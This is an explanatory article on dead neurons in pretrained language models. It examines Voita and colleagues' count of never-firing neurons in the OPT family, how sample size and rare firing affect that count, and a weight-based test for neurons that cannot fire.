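# Dead neurons in pretrained language models and how their share changes with model size

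## What is a dead neuron in a language model?

A dead neuron is a unit in a neural network that outputs zero on every input in a large test. Dead neurons can make up a large part of a language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports that in some layers of OPT-66B, a model Meta released in 2022, more than 70% of the neurons never switched on across a large and varied collection of text, and that the share of dead neurons grew with model size. The 66B stands for 66 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and model size is usually measured by how many there are.

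Following a piece of text through the model helps show what a dead neuron fails to do. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The OPT models use the tokenizer of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, whose vocabulary has roughly 50,000 entries. It treats "School" and "school" as different tokens, and it also distinguishes "school" with a space in front from "school" without one. For each token the model looks up a vector, called the token's embedding. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the report that introduced the family, gives the embedding's length as 768 numbers in the smallest model and 9,216 in OPT-66B.

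Like nearly all large language models, OPT is a transformer, a stack of layers of the same design that process the vectors in turn. Later work on neurons has widely adopted the description of this stack in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer has two parts, and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The first part, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP (often called FFN, for feed-forward network), works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

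The vector that leaves the last layer is the embedding plus the vectors that the attention parts and the MLPs add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, writes out this sum layer by layer. A component that adds a vector of zeros does not change the sum.

### What one neuron computes

The neurons sit inside the MLPs. An MLP widens the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the widened vector, and projects the result back to the original length. Each entry of the widened vector, after the nonlinear function, is one neuron. In the classical design that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, and the whole computation then comes down to a sum over neurons, the form in which Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write it. With a bias term, which OPT has, it reads:

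MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the MLP, usually after layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Neuron i has a list of input weights wᵢ, as long as x. It multiplies x by these weights entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds the bias bᵢ, a single number. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. ReLU then replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Finally, the neuron's output scales a second list of weights, vᵢ, and the MLP adds that scaled list to the residual stream. (The textbook version also adds one constant vector at the end. It is the same for every token whatever the neurons do, so it has no bearing on which of them are dead.)

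The width of an MLP is the number of neurons in it. The width is typically four times the dimension of the residual stream, according to Elhage and colleagues. At that ratio, each MLP in OPT-66B has 36,864 neurons, as many as all twelve MLPs of the smallest OPT model combined.

As a toy example, let a neuron have input weights (1, −2) and bias −1. For a token with vector (4, 1), the pre-activation is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the neuron adds 1 times v to the stream. For a token with vector (1, 3), the pre-activation is 1 − 6 − 1 = −6, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing. Deleting the neuron would not change the MLP's output for this second token.

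A neuron's weights and bias define a boundary in the space of possible input vectors. With two-dimensional inputs the boundary is a line, and in a real model it is a flat surface in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The neuron fires, meaning that its output is above zero, for vectors on one side of the boundary. For vectors on the other side the output is 0 regardless of their distance from the boundary, since −6 and −0.001 both become 0. A neuron is dead on a sample of text if the vector of every token in the sample lies on the side where the output is 0, and live if it fires on at least one token.

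ReLU makes the definition of a dead neuron exact. A neuron's output is either zero or positive, so nobody has to choose a threshold below which it counts as negligible. Voita and colleagues call the distinction between active and inactive neurons trivial for OPT. Asking whether an entry of the residual stream is dead would make little sense, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, while nothing in the architecture singles out one entry of the stream. One could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that connect the layers to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

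Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the text sample. A neuron that responds only to a rare phrase will look dead in any text that lacks the phrase, so "dead" is a weaker claim than "unable to fire". The label can also change during training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) points out that a neuron that stays at zero throughout one batch of training text can start firing later.

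### Dead fraction and activation sparsity

A neuron in a language model's MLP fires on a token when its output is nonzero. Its firing rate is the share of tokens in a sample on which it fires, and a neuron that fires on none of them is dead. A layer's dead fraction is the share of its neurons that are dead. The layer's activation sparsity is the share of its neurons that output zero on a given token, averaged over all tokens in the sample.

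Activation sparsity is therefore one minus the average firing rate. The dead fraction cannot exceed it, because every cell in a dead neuron's row is unmarked. A layer with 70% dead neurons is at least 70% sparse, but a layer can be that sparse with fewer dead neurons, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each, and exactly 30 fire on each token. In the first layer, the same 100 neurons take turns firing and the other 900 never fire. In the second, all 1,000 take turns. Activation sparsity is 97% in both layers, but the dead fraction is 90% in the first and zero in the second. If the live neurons in each layer fire equally often, each one fires on 30% of tokens in the first layer and 3% in the second.

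An engineer who wants to make the model smaller or faster could permanently remove 900 neurons from the first layer and get identical outputs on the whole sample. Every neuron in the second layer is active at least once on the sample, so the engineer could only skip the neurons that are at zero for each token if the output has to stay the same.

Papers do not always distinguish the share of dead neurons from activation sparsity. Voita and colleagues call the larger OPT models sparser both because they have more dead neurons and because their live neurons fire less often. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, define activation sparsity as a large share of zero or near-zero values in patterns that depend on the input. Read strictly, this definition excludes dead neurons, whose zeros don't depend on the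 input. Li and colleagues instead report the percentage of non-zero values. A low percentage could come from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do, so they also measured how often each neuron fires in T5, a Google language model from 2019. About 3% of T5's neurons were active on a typical token, and the model resembled the second of the two invented layers.

### ReLU and its successors

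Most current open models no longer use plain ReLU. Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU map strongly negative pre-activations to values near zero but almost never exactly zero, so counting dead neurons requires a tolerance. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) uses a band from −0.1 to 0.1. In a gated MLP, each neuron's output is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. The common version, SwiGLU, uses SiLU for the gate.

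The share of exact zeros depends heavily on the activation function. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that, in a language model of about 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of activation values were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. According to *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gated designs have largely replaced the ReLU and GELU MLPs of early transformers, and SwiGLU is the most widely adopted. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 architecture is one exception. It uses squared ReLU, which still gives an exact zero for every negative pre-activation. *Training nGPT* (2026) started from that architecture but ended up favouring SwiGLU for its own models.

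### Wider or deeper

Developers can make a transformer larger by widening its MLPs, normally along with the residual stream, or by adding layers. Widening adds neurons to each layer, and all neurons in a layer receive the same input vector. New layers contain neurons whose input earlier layers have already processed. Doubling the width of both the MLPs and the residual stream quadruples the number of weights in each MLP, while doubling the number of layers only doubles the total number of MLP weights.

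In the OPT family, depth and width both grow with model size. From the smallest model to OPT-66B, the number of layers rises from 12 to 64, about fivefold, and the width of the stream rises from 768 to 9,216, twelvefold. According to the architecture table from Zhang and colleagues, a few steps between sizes change the width but not the number of layers. For example, the 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion-parameter models both have 32 layers, but their widths are 2,560 and 4,096. No step adds layers at a fixed width, so a trend across OPT cannot show the effect of depth alone. Measuring that effect requires models trained for the purpose, with one dimension varied and the other held constant, as Li and colleagues did with T5.

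Today's developers have not settled on one shape either. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with 52 layers and 19,968 neurons in each MLP, three times the length of its stream. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) compares OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model with a Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them per token. The two models use a similar number of parameters per token, but gpt-oss has 24 layers with 2,880 neurons per expert, and Qwen3 has 48 layers with 768. The only controlled comparison Raschka found was in Google's Gemma 2 report, where the wider of two 9-billion-parameter designs scored slightly higher, averaging 52.0 against 50.8 over four benchmarks.

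The dead fraction of a layer can rise even as its number of live neurons increases. If a layer grows from 10,000 to 20,000 neurons and its dead fraction rises from 20% to 50%, its live neurons rise from 8,000 to 10,000, so adding 10,000 neurons yields only 2,000 more live ones. In the OPT family, the dead fraction broadly rises with model size. It is harder to establish why it rises there and in which other models it does, especially now that most developers have stopped using ReLU, the activation function that made dead neurons easy to count.

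## How many neurons never fire in the OPT models?

Voita and colleagues released their count of dead neurons in September 2023. The final version, published in August 2024 in the computational linguistics series Findings of the ACL, has the same results for dead neurons. Most earlier studies of neurons looked at a single model. Voita and colleagues studied eight OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. They did not include the ninth, OPT-175B, which Meta offered to researchers only on request.

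### The models

Zhang and colleagues list the number of layers and the width of the residual stream for each model size, but not the number of neurons. The last two columns below therefore assume that each MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is the usual ratio.

| Model | Layers | Length of the stream | Neurons per MLP | Neurons in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
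| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| OPT-350M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 819,200 |
| OPT-30B | 48 | 7,168 | 28,672 | 1,376,256 |
| OPT-66B | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 2,359,296 |
| OPT-175B | 96 | 12,288 | 49,152 | 4,718,592 |

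The parameter count of OPT-66B supports the assumption that its MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream. If d is the width of the stream, each layer then has about 4d² attention weights and 8d² MLP weights. With d = 9,216 and 64 layers, that makes 65.2 billion weights, and the token embeddings add almost another half billion. Voita and colleagues also mention neuron 35,511 of one layer in OPT-66B, and an MLP only three times as wide as the stream would have too few neurons for that index.

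The OPT models differ in training settings as well as size. According to Zhang and colleagues, the peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, falls from 0.0006 for OPT-125M to 0.00008 for OPT-66B. The batch size, the amount of text per training step, rises from half a million tokens to 4 million and then drops to 2 million for OPT-66B. Meta released one model of each size, so any trend across the family rests on eight training runs in which several settings changed together.

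### The text sample and the procedure

Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons on more than 20 million tokens and ran the study's other experiments on more than 5 million. They used the larger sample because rare patterns are more likely to appear in more text, but 20 million tokens is still only about one for every 9,000 in OPT's training data.

Much of the sample comes from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Voita and colleagues took Wikipedia articles, DeepMind's mathematics exercises and Hacker News comments from its validation and test parts, which developers normally hold back from training. They added Reddit discussions and computer code. To count dead neurons, they also added more Wikipedia, mathematics and code, and four other kinds of text from the Pile: European Parliament proceedings, American legal documents, abstracts of medical papers, and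 Stack Exchange questions and answers.

None of those four is among the Pile subsets that Zhang and colleagues list in OPT's training data. Meta's team dropped some subsets because they made training unstable in a test at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, and others because the team judged them unsuitable. Neurons could therefore fire in the sample on kinds of text that were at most a minor part of training. OPT's training data also included novels, news stories, patents and film subtitles, but Voita and colleagues name no source of that kind for their sample.

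It is hard to tell from OPT alone how much such gaps matter. Evidence from newer open models suggests they may matter little. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, reports that 99.7% of the neurons it classed as dead were dead on every dataset tested, although it defines "dead" differently.

Running the largest model was the practical obstacle. At two bytes per weight, OPT-66B takes up about 132 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on each of the GPUs with which Meta trained OPT-175B. Voita and colleagues kept the model in the computer's ordinary memory and loaded one layer at a time onto a single GPU. Since the input to each layer is the output of the layer before it, the procedure goes through the layers in order:

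1. Load a layer onto the GPU.
2. Run the token vectors through it and record which neurons have an output above zero.
3. Keep the resulting vectors as input for the next layer, and replace the layer with that next one.

One layer of OPT-66B takes up only about 2 gigabytes. The method also requires only a forward pass through the text, with no training and no gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights.

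Dead neurons can be counted by keeping one yes-or-no flag per neuron, which changes the first time the neuron fires. After the last token, the neurons whose flags have never changed are the dead ones. This avoids storing every output, of which OPT-66B's 2.36 million neurons produce about 47 trillion on 20 million tokens. Using a counter instead of a flag also gives each neuron's firing rate.

### What the count found

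Voita and colleagues plot the share of dead neurons in every layer of every OPT model. They report that this share rises with model size, but the only percentage they give in the text is for OPT-66B, where more than 70% of the neurons in some layers are dead. The exception to the trend is OPT-350M, which has no dead neurons and places layer normalisation differently from the other models.

If exactly 70% of its neurons were dead, a layer of OPT-66B would have 25,805 dead neurons and 11,059 live ones. The live neurons would slightly outnumber all the neurons in a layer of OPT-2.7B, so the high share of dead neurons does not mean that the layer has fewer live neurons than a layer in a small model.

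Dead neurons are concentrated in the first half of the network's layers, and Voita and colleagues call the second half fully "alive". Many of the neurons that do fire in the first half respond to only a handful of tokens.

Within a model, the live neurons fire most rarely in the layers that have the most dead neurons. The two effects multiply. If D is the dead fraction of a layer and f is the average firing rate of its live neurons, the share of the layer's neurons that fire on a typical token is

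(1 − D) × f

As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and the live ones each fire on 2% of tokens. Then 0.6% of the layer's neurons fire on a typical token, or about 220 of the 36,864 in an OPT-66B layer. If none were dead and the firing rate were the same, about 740 would fire.

Voita and colleagues' heading describes only the first half of the model as sparse, because many neurons there stay silent on all tokens. The later layers have hardly any dead neurons, but most of their neurons are still silent on any one token. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, measured activation sparsity above 90% in every layer of an OPT model. In OPT-6.7B, the second-to-last layer has the lowest activation sparsity, at 92.83%, according to *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024). If practically all neurons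 there are live, the average one fires on about 7% of tokens.

### A layer's share and the model's share

"More than 70% in some layers" does not mean that most of OPT-66B is dead. Every layer of the model has the same number of neurons, so the dead fraction of the whole model is the plain average of the 64 layers' dead fractions:

D(model) = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆₄) / 64

Any one layer's share of dead neurons has little effect on this average, and the second half of the network adds almost nothing to it. If the last 32 layers had no dead neurons, the whole model's share would be only 50% even if every neuron in the first 32 layers were dead.

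Setting a lower ceiling requires assuming a maximum dead fraction for any layer, because "more than 70%" gives no upper limit. If no layer were more than 80% dead, at most 40% of the model's neurons, or about 940,000, could be dead. Even this ceiling is high, because it assumes that all 32 early layers are 80% dead, while Voita and colleagues report more than 70% only for some of them. For illustration, if the dead fraction rose evenly from zero at the first layer to 75% and fell evenly back to zero halfway through the network, about 19% of the model's neurons would be dead.

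The layers with dead neurons may also make up less than half the network. Later in the study, when discussing other neurons, Voita and colleagues describe the sparse stage as roughly the first third of the model. If dead neurons were confined to 21 layers instead of 32, and no layer had more than 80%, at most about 26% of the model's neurons would be dead.

The study's wording also implies a weak lower limit. "Some layers" means at least two, and if 70% of the neurons in two layers are dead, they make up 2.2% of the model's neurons. Going by the text, the dead fraction of OPT-66B is therefore between about 2% and 50%.

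The ceiling on the dead fraction depends on the claim that the second half of the layers has no dead neurons, but it would rise only slightly if a few were dead. Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that 0.24% of neurons were dead in the middle layer of OPT-6.7B and 0.14% in the last. If 0.24% of the neurons in every layer of the second half of OPT-66B were dead, the model's dead fraction would rise by 0.12 percentage points.

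Mirzadeh and colleagues provide a separate upper bound on the share of dead neurons in OPT-6.7B. They gave the model prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tracked the share of neurons that had not yet fired after each token. After 150 tokens, about half of the model's neurons had still not fired, on average over the prompts. That share can only fall as the model reads more text, so at most about half of the neurons can be dead on any sample that includes those prompts. On a sample of millions of tokens, the true share is probably well below that.

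Dead neurons account for a smaller share of a model's parameters than of its neurons, because MLPs hold only about two thirds of the weights in an OPT layer and attention holds the rest. If half the neurons in OPT-66B were dead, their input and output weights would make up about a third of the model's parameters.

### Neurons that fire only at the start of a text

While examining dead neurons, Voita and colleagues found some neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its content. This is possible because OPT adds to each token's embedding a vector that depends only on the token's position, from 1 to 2,048, and a neuron can respond to that vector regardless of the words.

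A neuron that fires at the first position of every sequence and nowhere else is live by definition. If every sequence has the full 2,048 tokens, the neuron fires on about 0.05% of tokens, or nearly 9,800 times in twenty million. Yet at the other 2,047 positions of each sequence it contributes nothing, like a dead neuron.

These neurons would count as dead if an analyst discarded the first few positions of each text. One reason to discard at least the first position is that OPT's input begins with a special marker token, which accounts for most of the firing of many neurons. Voita and colleagues excluded the marker when they searched for neurons that respond to particular words, but they mention no such exclusion for the dead-neuron count. If that sample included the marker, neurons that fire only on it were counted as live, and excluding it would have raised the dead fraction by an unknown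 amount.

The length of the texts also affects how many neurons look dead. Voita and colleagues looked for neurons whose firing depends strongly on position, and found some that fire only beyond a certain point in the sequence. These neurons would look dead in a sample of short texts but live in a sample of full-length sequences.

Their search does not reveal how many neurons fire only at the very start, because its threshold excludes them. For each neuron, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between firing and position, a measure of how much knowing a token's position helps to predict whether the neuron fires:

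I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is 2,048, fₚ is the neuron's firing rate at position p, f is its firing rate over all positions, and the sum runs over all positions. They kept the neurons with I above 0.05.

Consider a neuron that always fires at the first k positions and never afterwards. Its firing is perfectly predictable from position, so it would seem an ideal candidate. But it is silent so much of the time that there is little to predict. Writing q for k/T, the formula reduces to

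I = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

For k = 5 and natural logarithms, this gives 0.017, a third of the threshold. To pass, the neuron would have to fire at the first 18 positions, or the first 12 if the logarithms are to base 2. A neuron that fires only sometimes at those positions scores even lower. The search for positional neurons therefore misses most of the neurons that prompted it, and their number in each model is unreported.

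### Other counts on OPT models

Voita and colleagues note in the 2024 version of their paper that Wes Gurnee and colleagues later confirmed two of its other findings in other models, including the one on positional neurons. Voita and colleagues cite no replication of the dead-neuron count.

Singh and Sajjad appear to have made the only independent count of dead neurons in an OPT model. They found that 23% of neurons in the first layer of OPT-6.7B were dead. For OPT, they counted a neuron as dead only if its output was exactly zero on the whole dataset, the same strict criterion that Voita and colleagues used. Their text came from five datasets: 10,000 reading-comprehension examples, 9,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks, 5,000 sentence-completion problems, and a training set of film reviews.

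Their result fits the pattern of dead neurons in the early layers and almost none in later ones. It cannot confirm the height of the peak, because they tested only three of the model's 32 layers. Many of their texts are short, so the count could include neurons that fire only at late positions.

Other studies of OPT have measured how unevenly firing is spread across neurons, but have not counted dead neurons. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that in the lower layers of an OPT model with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the most active 20% of neurons account for more than 80% of the firing. The researchers saw no strong concentration of this kind in models of about 1 billion parameters. They suspect that those models may be too small to show it, but say they do not fully understand the difference.

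The WikiText experiment of Mirzadeh and colleagues also shows this unevenness. OPT-6.7B has an average activation sparsity of 97%. In a layer with that sparsity, if all neurons were equally likely to fire and did so independently of earlier tokens, about 1% (0.97^150) would still be silent after 150 tokens. The measured average over the model was about 50%. Some of those silent neurons are presumably dead and others fire only on subjects absent from the prompt, but one short prompt is not enough to tell them apart.

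Such figures are not interchangeable with dead fractions, mainly because the sample sizes differ. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured their "never fired" share on 150 tokens. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* studies a different ReLU model and uses batches of 8,192 tokens. Voita and colleagues used about 20 million tokens. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens would most likely be silent in either of the smaller samples but would fire about 200 times in the largest.

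The count by Voita and colleagues seems to be the only one for the models above 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of dead neurons is highest. The OPT weights are public and the procedure needs only one GPU, so anyone could repeat the count on a larger sample or with the first positions left out.

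## Are these neurons dead, or do they fire too rarely to be caught?

A neuron that never fired on the 20 million tokens in the study by Voita and colleagues may be unable to fire on any text, or it may fire only on text so rare that the sample contained none. The count is the same either way, but a short calculation shows how rare the firing would have to be.

### What silence on a sample rules out

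Suppose a neuron fires on a share p of all tokens, and each of the N tokens in a sample is an independent draw. The neuron stays silent on one token with probability 1 − p, so it stays silent on all of them with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A neuron that fires on a fraction p of tokens will fire pN times on average in a sample of N tokens. If that average is one, the neuron never fires in 37% of samples, and if it is three, the neuron never fires in 5%. So if a neuron never fires in N tokens, its firing rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

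Sample sizes in the literature range from the 8,192-token batches of *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* to the 20 million tokens of the OPT count. Li and colleagues looked for dead neurons in T5-Base on 409,600 tokens (800 examples of 512 tokens each).

| Sample size (tokens) | Used for | Upper bound on the rate of a silent neuron | As one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
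| 8,192 | a small ReLU transformer | 3.7 in 10,000 | 2,700 |
| 409,600 | T5-Base | 7.3 in a million | 137,000 |
| 1 million | round figure, for comparison | 3 in a million | 333,000 |
| 20 million | the OPT models | 1.5 in 10 million | 6.7 million |

Dead features are also hard to tell from rare ones in sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a language model's activations into interpretable features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the share of features silent in a single batch as a noisy measure, because rare features often count as dead. The paper's main measure uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, which lower the bound on a silent feature's firing rate to 3 in 10 million tokens for the shortest window and 6 in 100 million for the longest.

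A neuron could fire rarely enough to satisfy the bound for OPT and still play a part in training. At 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens, it would fire on about 27,000 of the roughly 180 billion tokens in OPT's training data. Each training step of OPT-66B used 2 million tokens, so the neuron would fire in about one in four steps.

A whole layer gives firmer evidence than a single neuron. Of the neurons that fire on more than 1.5 in 10 million tokens, at most about 5% should stay silent on 20 million independent tokens. So if 70% of a layer stays silent, at least 68% of its neurons must fire less often than that, and bad luck in sampling cannot explain the OPT count. Either most of the silent neurons are dead, or such a layer of OPT-66B has many thousands of neurons that each fire less than once in several million tokens. Rare single tokens could hardly account for so many neurons, since the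 vocabulary has only about 50,000 entries, but rare combinations of tokens could, since there are 2.5 billion possible pairs.

Sample size cannot explain why T5 looks so different from OPT, either. A smaller sample makes more neurons look dead, yet Li and colleagues found none in T5-Base with about a fiftieth as much text. But their sample could have missed rarer neurons. The least active neuron in the first encoder layer fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or about four tokens in the sample, and one that fired a tenth as often would have had a two-in-three chance of looking dead.

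### Why real text weakens the bound

The 3/N rule assumes independent tokens, but the tokens that make a given neuron fire tend to occur together in the same documents. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron of this kind in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. From a pool of functions in six programming languages, the ones that activated the neuron most matched the JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. A ReLU neuron that selective could fire many times in one script and never in a sample without JavaScript.

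To correct the bound, let m be the average number of firings in a document where the neuron fires at all. The expected number of such documents in the sample is pN/m instead of pN. The chance of silence becomes about e^(−pN/m), and the bound becomes

3m / N

If a neuron fires ten times in each document that activates it, 20 million tokens are equivalent to only 2 million independent ones, and the upper bound on its firing rate rises from 1.5 in 10 million to 1.5 in a million. At a hundred firings per document, it rises to 1.5 in 100,000. A sample of many short documents therefore catches more neurons than one of a few long documents with the same number of tokens.

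The correction still assumes that the sample has the same mixture of text as the data of interest. A neuron that fires only on patents, which were part of OPT's training data, could stay silent on any sample without them, however large.

### How rare firing could create a trend with size

If neurons in larger models fire less often, more of them will never fire in a sample of a given size. The measured dead fraction would then rise with model size even if every neuron in every model could fire.

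In an invented example, a layer in the smaller model has 1,000 neurons whose firing rates fall into four groups. The larger model has the same four groups, but each rate is a third as high. The table gives the expected number of neurons that never fire on 20 million independent tokens.

| Firing rate in the smaller model | Neurons | Silent in the smaller model | Silent in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
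| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 150 | 20 | 77 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 82 | 94 |
| All | 1,000 | 102 | 171 |

The measured dead fraction rises from 10.2% to 17.1%, although every neuron in both models can fire. Dividing the firing rates by three again would raise it to 24.5%, and doing so once more would raise it to 35.8%. The half of the neurons that fire on one token in 1,000 stay far above the detection limit throughout. The measured fraction would reach 70% at this sample size only if most neurons' firing rates started much lower or fell much further.

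The example depends on firing rates falling as models grow, as they do among OPT's live neurons. The real fall may be steeper than Voita and colleagues measured, because their average excludes the rarest-firing neurons once they count as dead. Live neurons also fire least in the layers with the most dead ones, as expected if the whole range of rates shifted downwards there. But an average over live neurons depends mostly on the ones that fire often, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons sit just below the detection limit.

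Dravid and colleagues give a reason to expect neurons in larger models to fire more rarely. They ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile through pairs of independently trained models and looked for neurons with matching activation patterns. The matched neurons were more likely to respond most strongly to code and mathematics in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones, although all the Pythia models had the same training data. They propose that many features compete for a limited number of neurons, and that larger models can devote single neurons to less important, often rarer, features.

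Several things limit how far this applies to dead neurons. The number of matched neurons grows roughly as the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the neuron count, so they make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. A random selection of the other neurons showed no comparable shift. Code made up 12% of the text and mathematics 3%, so a neuron could specialise in either and still fire many times in 20 million tokens. A neuron that never fires cannot be included in the comparison, because correlation is undefined for a constant output.

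### The reply from Voita and colleagues

Voita and colleagues accept that some of the silent neurons may correspond to patterns too rare to appear in their data, but argue that this would only strengthen their account. They propose that the early layers of a network deal mainly with simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some of them to single patterns. A neuron that fires only for an extremely rare pattern would be an extreme case of this.

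The reply is a fair defence of dedicated neurons, but it makes the account hard to test by counting silent neurons, since they would support it whether they are spare or respond to something very rare. Removing spare neurons would not harm the model, while removing rare detectors could damage it on exactly the text that a test set is least likely to contain. The distinction also matters for model size, because larger models could be leaving more neurons unused or using them for finer distinctions.

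Voita and colleagues argue that early layers can dedicate neurons to simple patterns because the number of these patterns is "not large". If so, it is odd that a layer would need some 25,000 neurons for patterns that hardly ever occur.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that in a fact-probing task, fewer than 10% of the neurons classed as inactive stayed inactive over the whole test set, so it advises caution in removing neurons. *Aurora* suggests that some neurons really are dead, because in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, almost exactly the same 5,600 or so neurons met its criteria for death on web text, code and mathematics. If these neurons specialised in code, for example, the code dataset should have revealed it.

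That overlap rules out broad specialisation, but the neurons could still be firing extremely rarely. *Aurora* classes a neuron as dead if its typical activation is below 5% of the layer's median and its input weights receive almost none of the training update. A neuron that fired strongly on one token in 10 million would have a tiny typical activation on all four datasets, and could well count as dead on each.

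### A test that needs only the weights

Testing a neuron on more text can show that it is live but can never prove that it is unable to fire. The weights can sometimes prove this, because in most OPT models the MLP's input first passes through layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which limits its size.

LayerNorm takes a token's vector of d numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation to get a vector z. It then multiplies z entry by entry with a learned gain g and adds a learned shift s. For any input, the entries of z sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d, so z has length at most √d. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) uses the same definition to prove that no single entry exceeds √d. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that the gain and shift cap the size of LayerNorm's output,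 however large the residual stream becomes.

For a neuron with input weights w and bias b, the pre-activation is

w · (g ⊙ z + s) + b = (g ⊙ w) · z + w · s + b

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Only z depends on the text. Since the entries of z sum to zero, adding the same number to every entry of g ⊙ w would change nothing, so one can subtract the mean of those entries. Call that operation P. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) derives the corresponding property of LayerNorm itself: subtracting the mean removes one fixed direction for any input, whereas RMSNorm, a variant without that subtraction, removes none.

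A dot product with a vector of limited length is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The largest possible pre-activation is therefore

√d · ‖P(g ⊙ w)‖ + w · s + b

where ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length. If this number is zero or less, the neuron is unreachable: no text, however strange, can make it fire.

For example, with d = 4, a gain of 1 in every entry, a shift of 0, and w = (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3), the weights already have mean zero, so P leaves them unchanged. Their length is √0.2 ≈ 0.447, and √4 × 0.447 = 0.894. With a bias of −1, the largest possible pre-activation is 0.894 − 1 = −0.106, so the neuron is unreachable. With a bias of −0.5, it is 0.394, so the neuron can fire, for instance at z = (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34).

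The formula follows from the definitions, and it can prove that a neuron never fires but not that it does. A neuron that passes the test as reachable may still never fire, because a real model may never produce a vector close to the one required. The test is weaker in larger models. With a gain of 1 and no shift, a neuron in OPT-66B is unreachable only if its bias is −96 times the length of its weight vector or lower, since √9,216 = 96. In the smallest OPT model, the factor is about −28. If z pointed in random directions, a bias of only −6 times the length would already limit the neuron to about one firing in a billion tokens. Real token vectors are not random, but the comparison suggests that the test will prove few neurons unreachable, even in layers where most are silent.

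If an MLP has no biases and its normalisation has no shift, the last two terms are zero, and what remains is positive unless P(g ⊙ w) is exactly zero. Practically every neuron in such a model is therefore reachable, so this bound cannot explain why any of them are silent.

*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) finds unreachable neurons in image classifiers by maximising each neuron's pre-activation over all valid images. It calls a ReLU neuron "stably inactive" if it outputs zero for every valid input. For handwritten digits, a valid input is any set of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. A language model's valid inputs are sequences of tokens, which are much harder to search, and nobody appears to have published a count of unreachable neurons for OPT or any other language model. The LayerNorm formula would give a minimum count from a single pass over the weights.

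### Dead fraction against sample size

The most informative measurement would be a plot, for each model size, of the dead fraction of each layer against N, the amount of text tested. As N grows, neurons that fire rarely would stop being counted as dead, so the curve would keep falling. It could not fall below the share of truly dead neurons, which stay silent at any N.

In the invented example above, every neuron can fire. Testing on ten times as much text, or 200 million tokens, would cut the measured dead fraction from 10.2% to 1.4% in the smaller model and from 17.1% to 5.2% in the larger one. If the silent neurons were dead, neither fraction would change.

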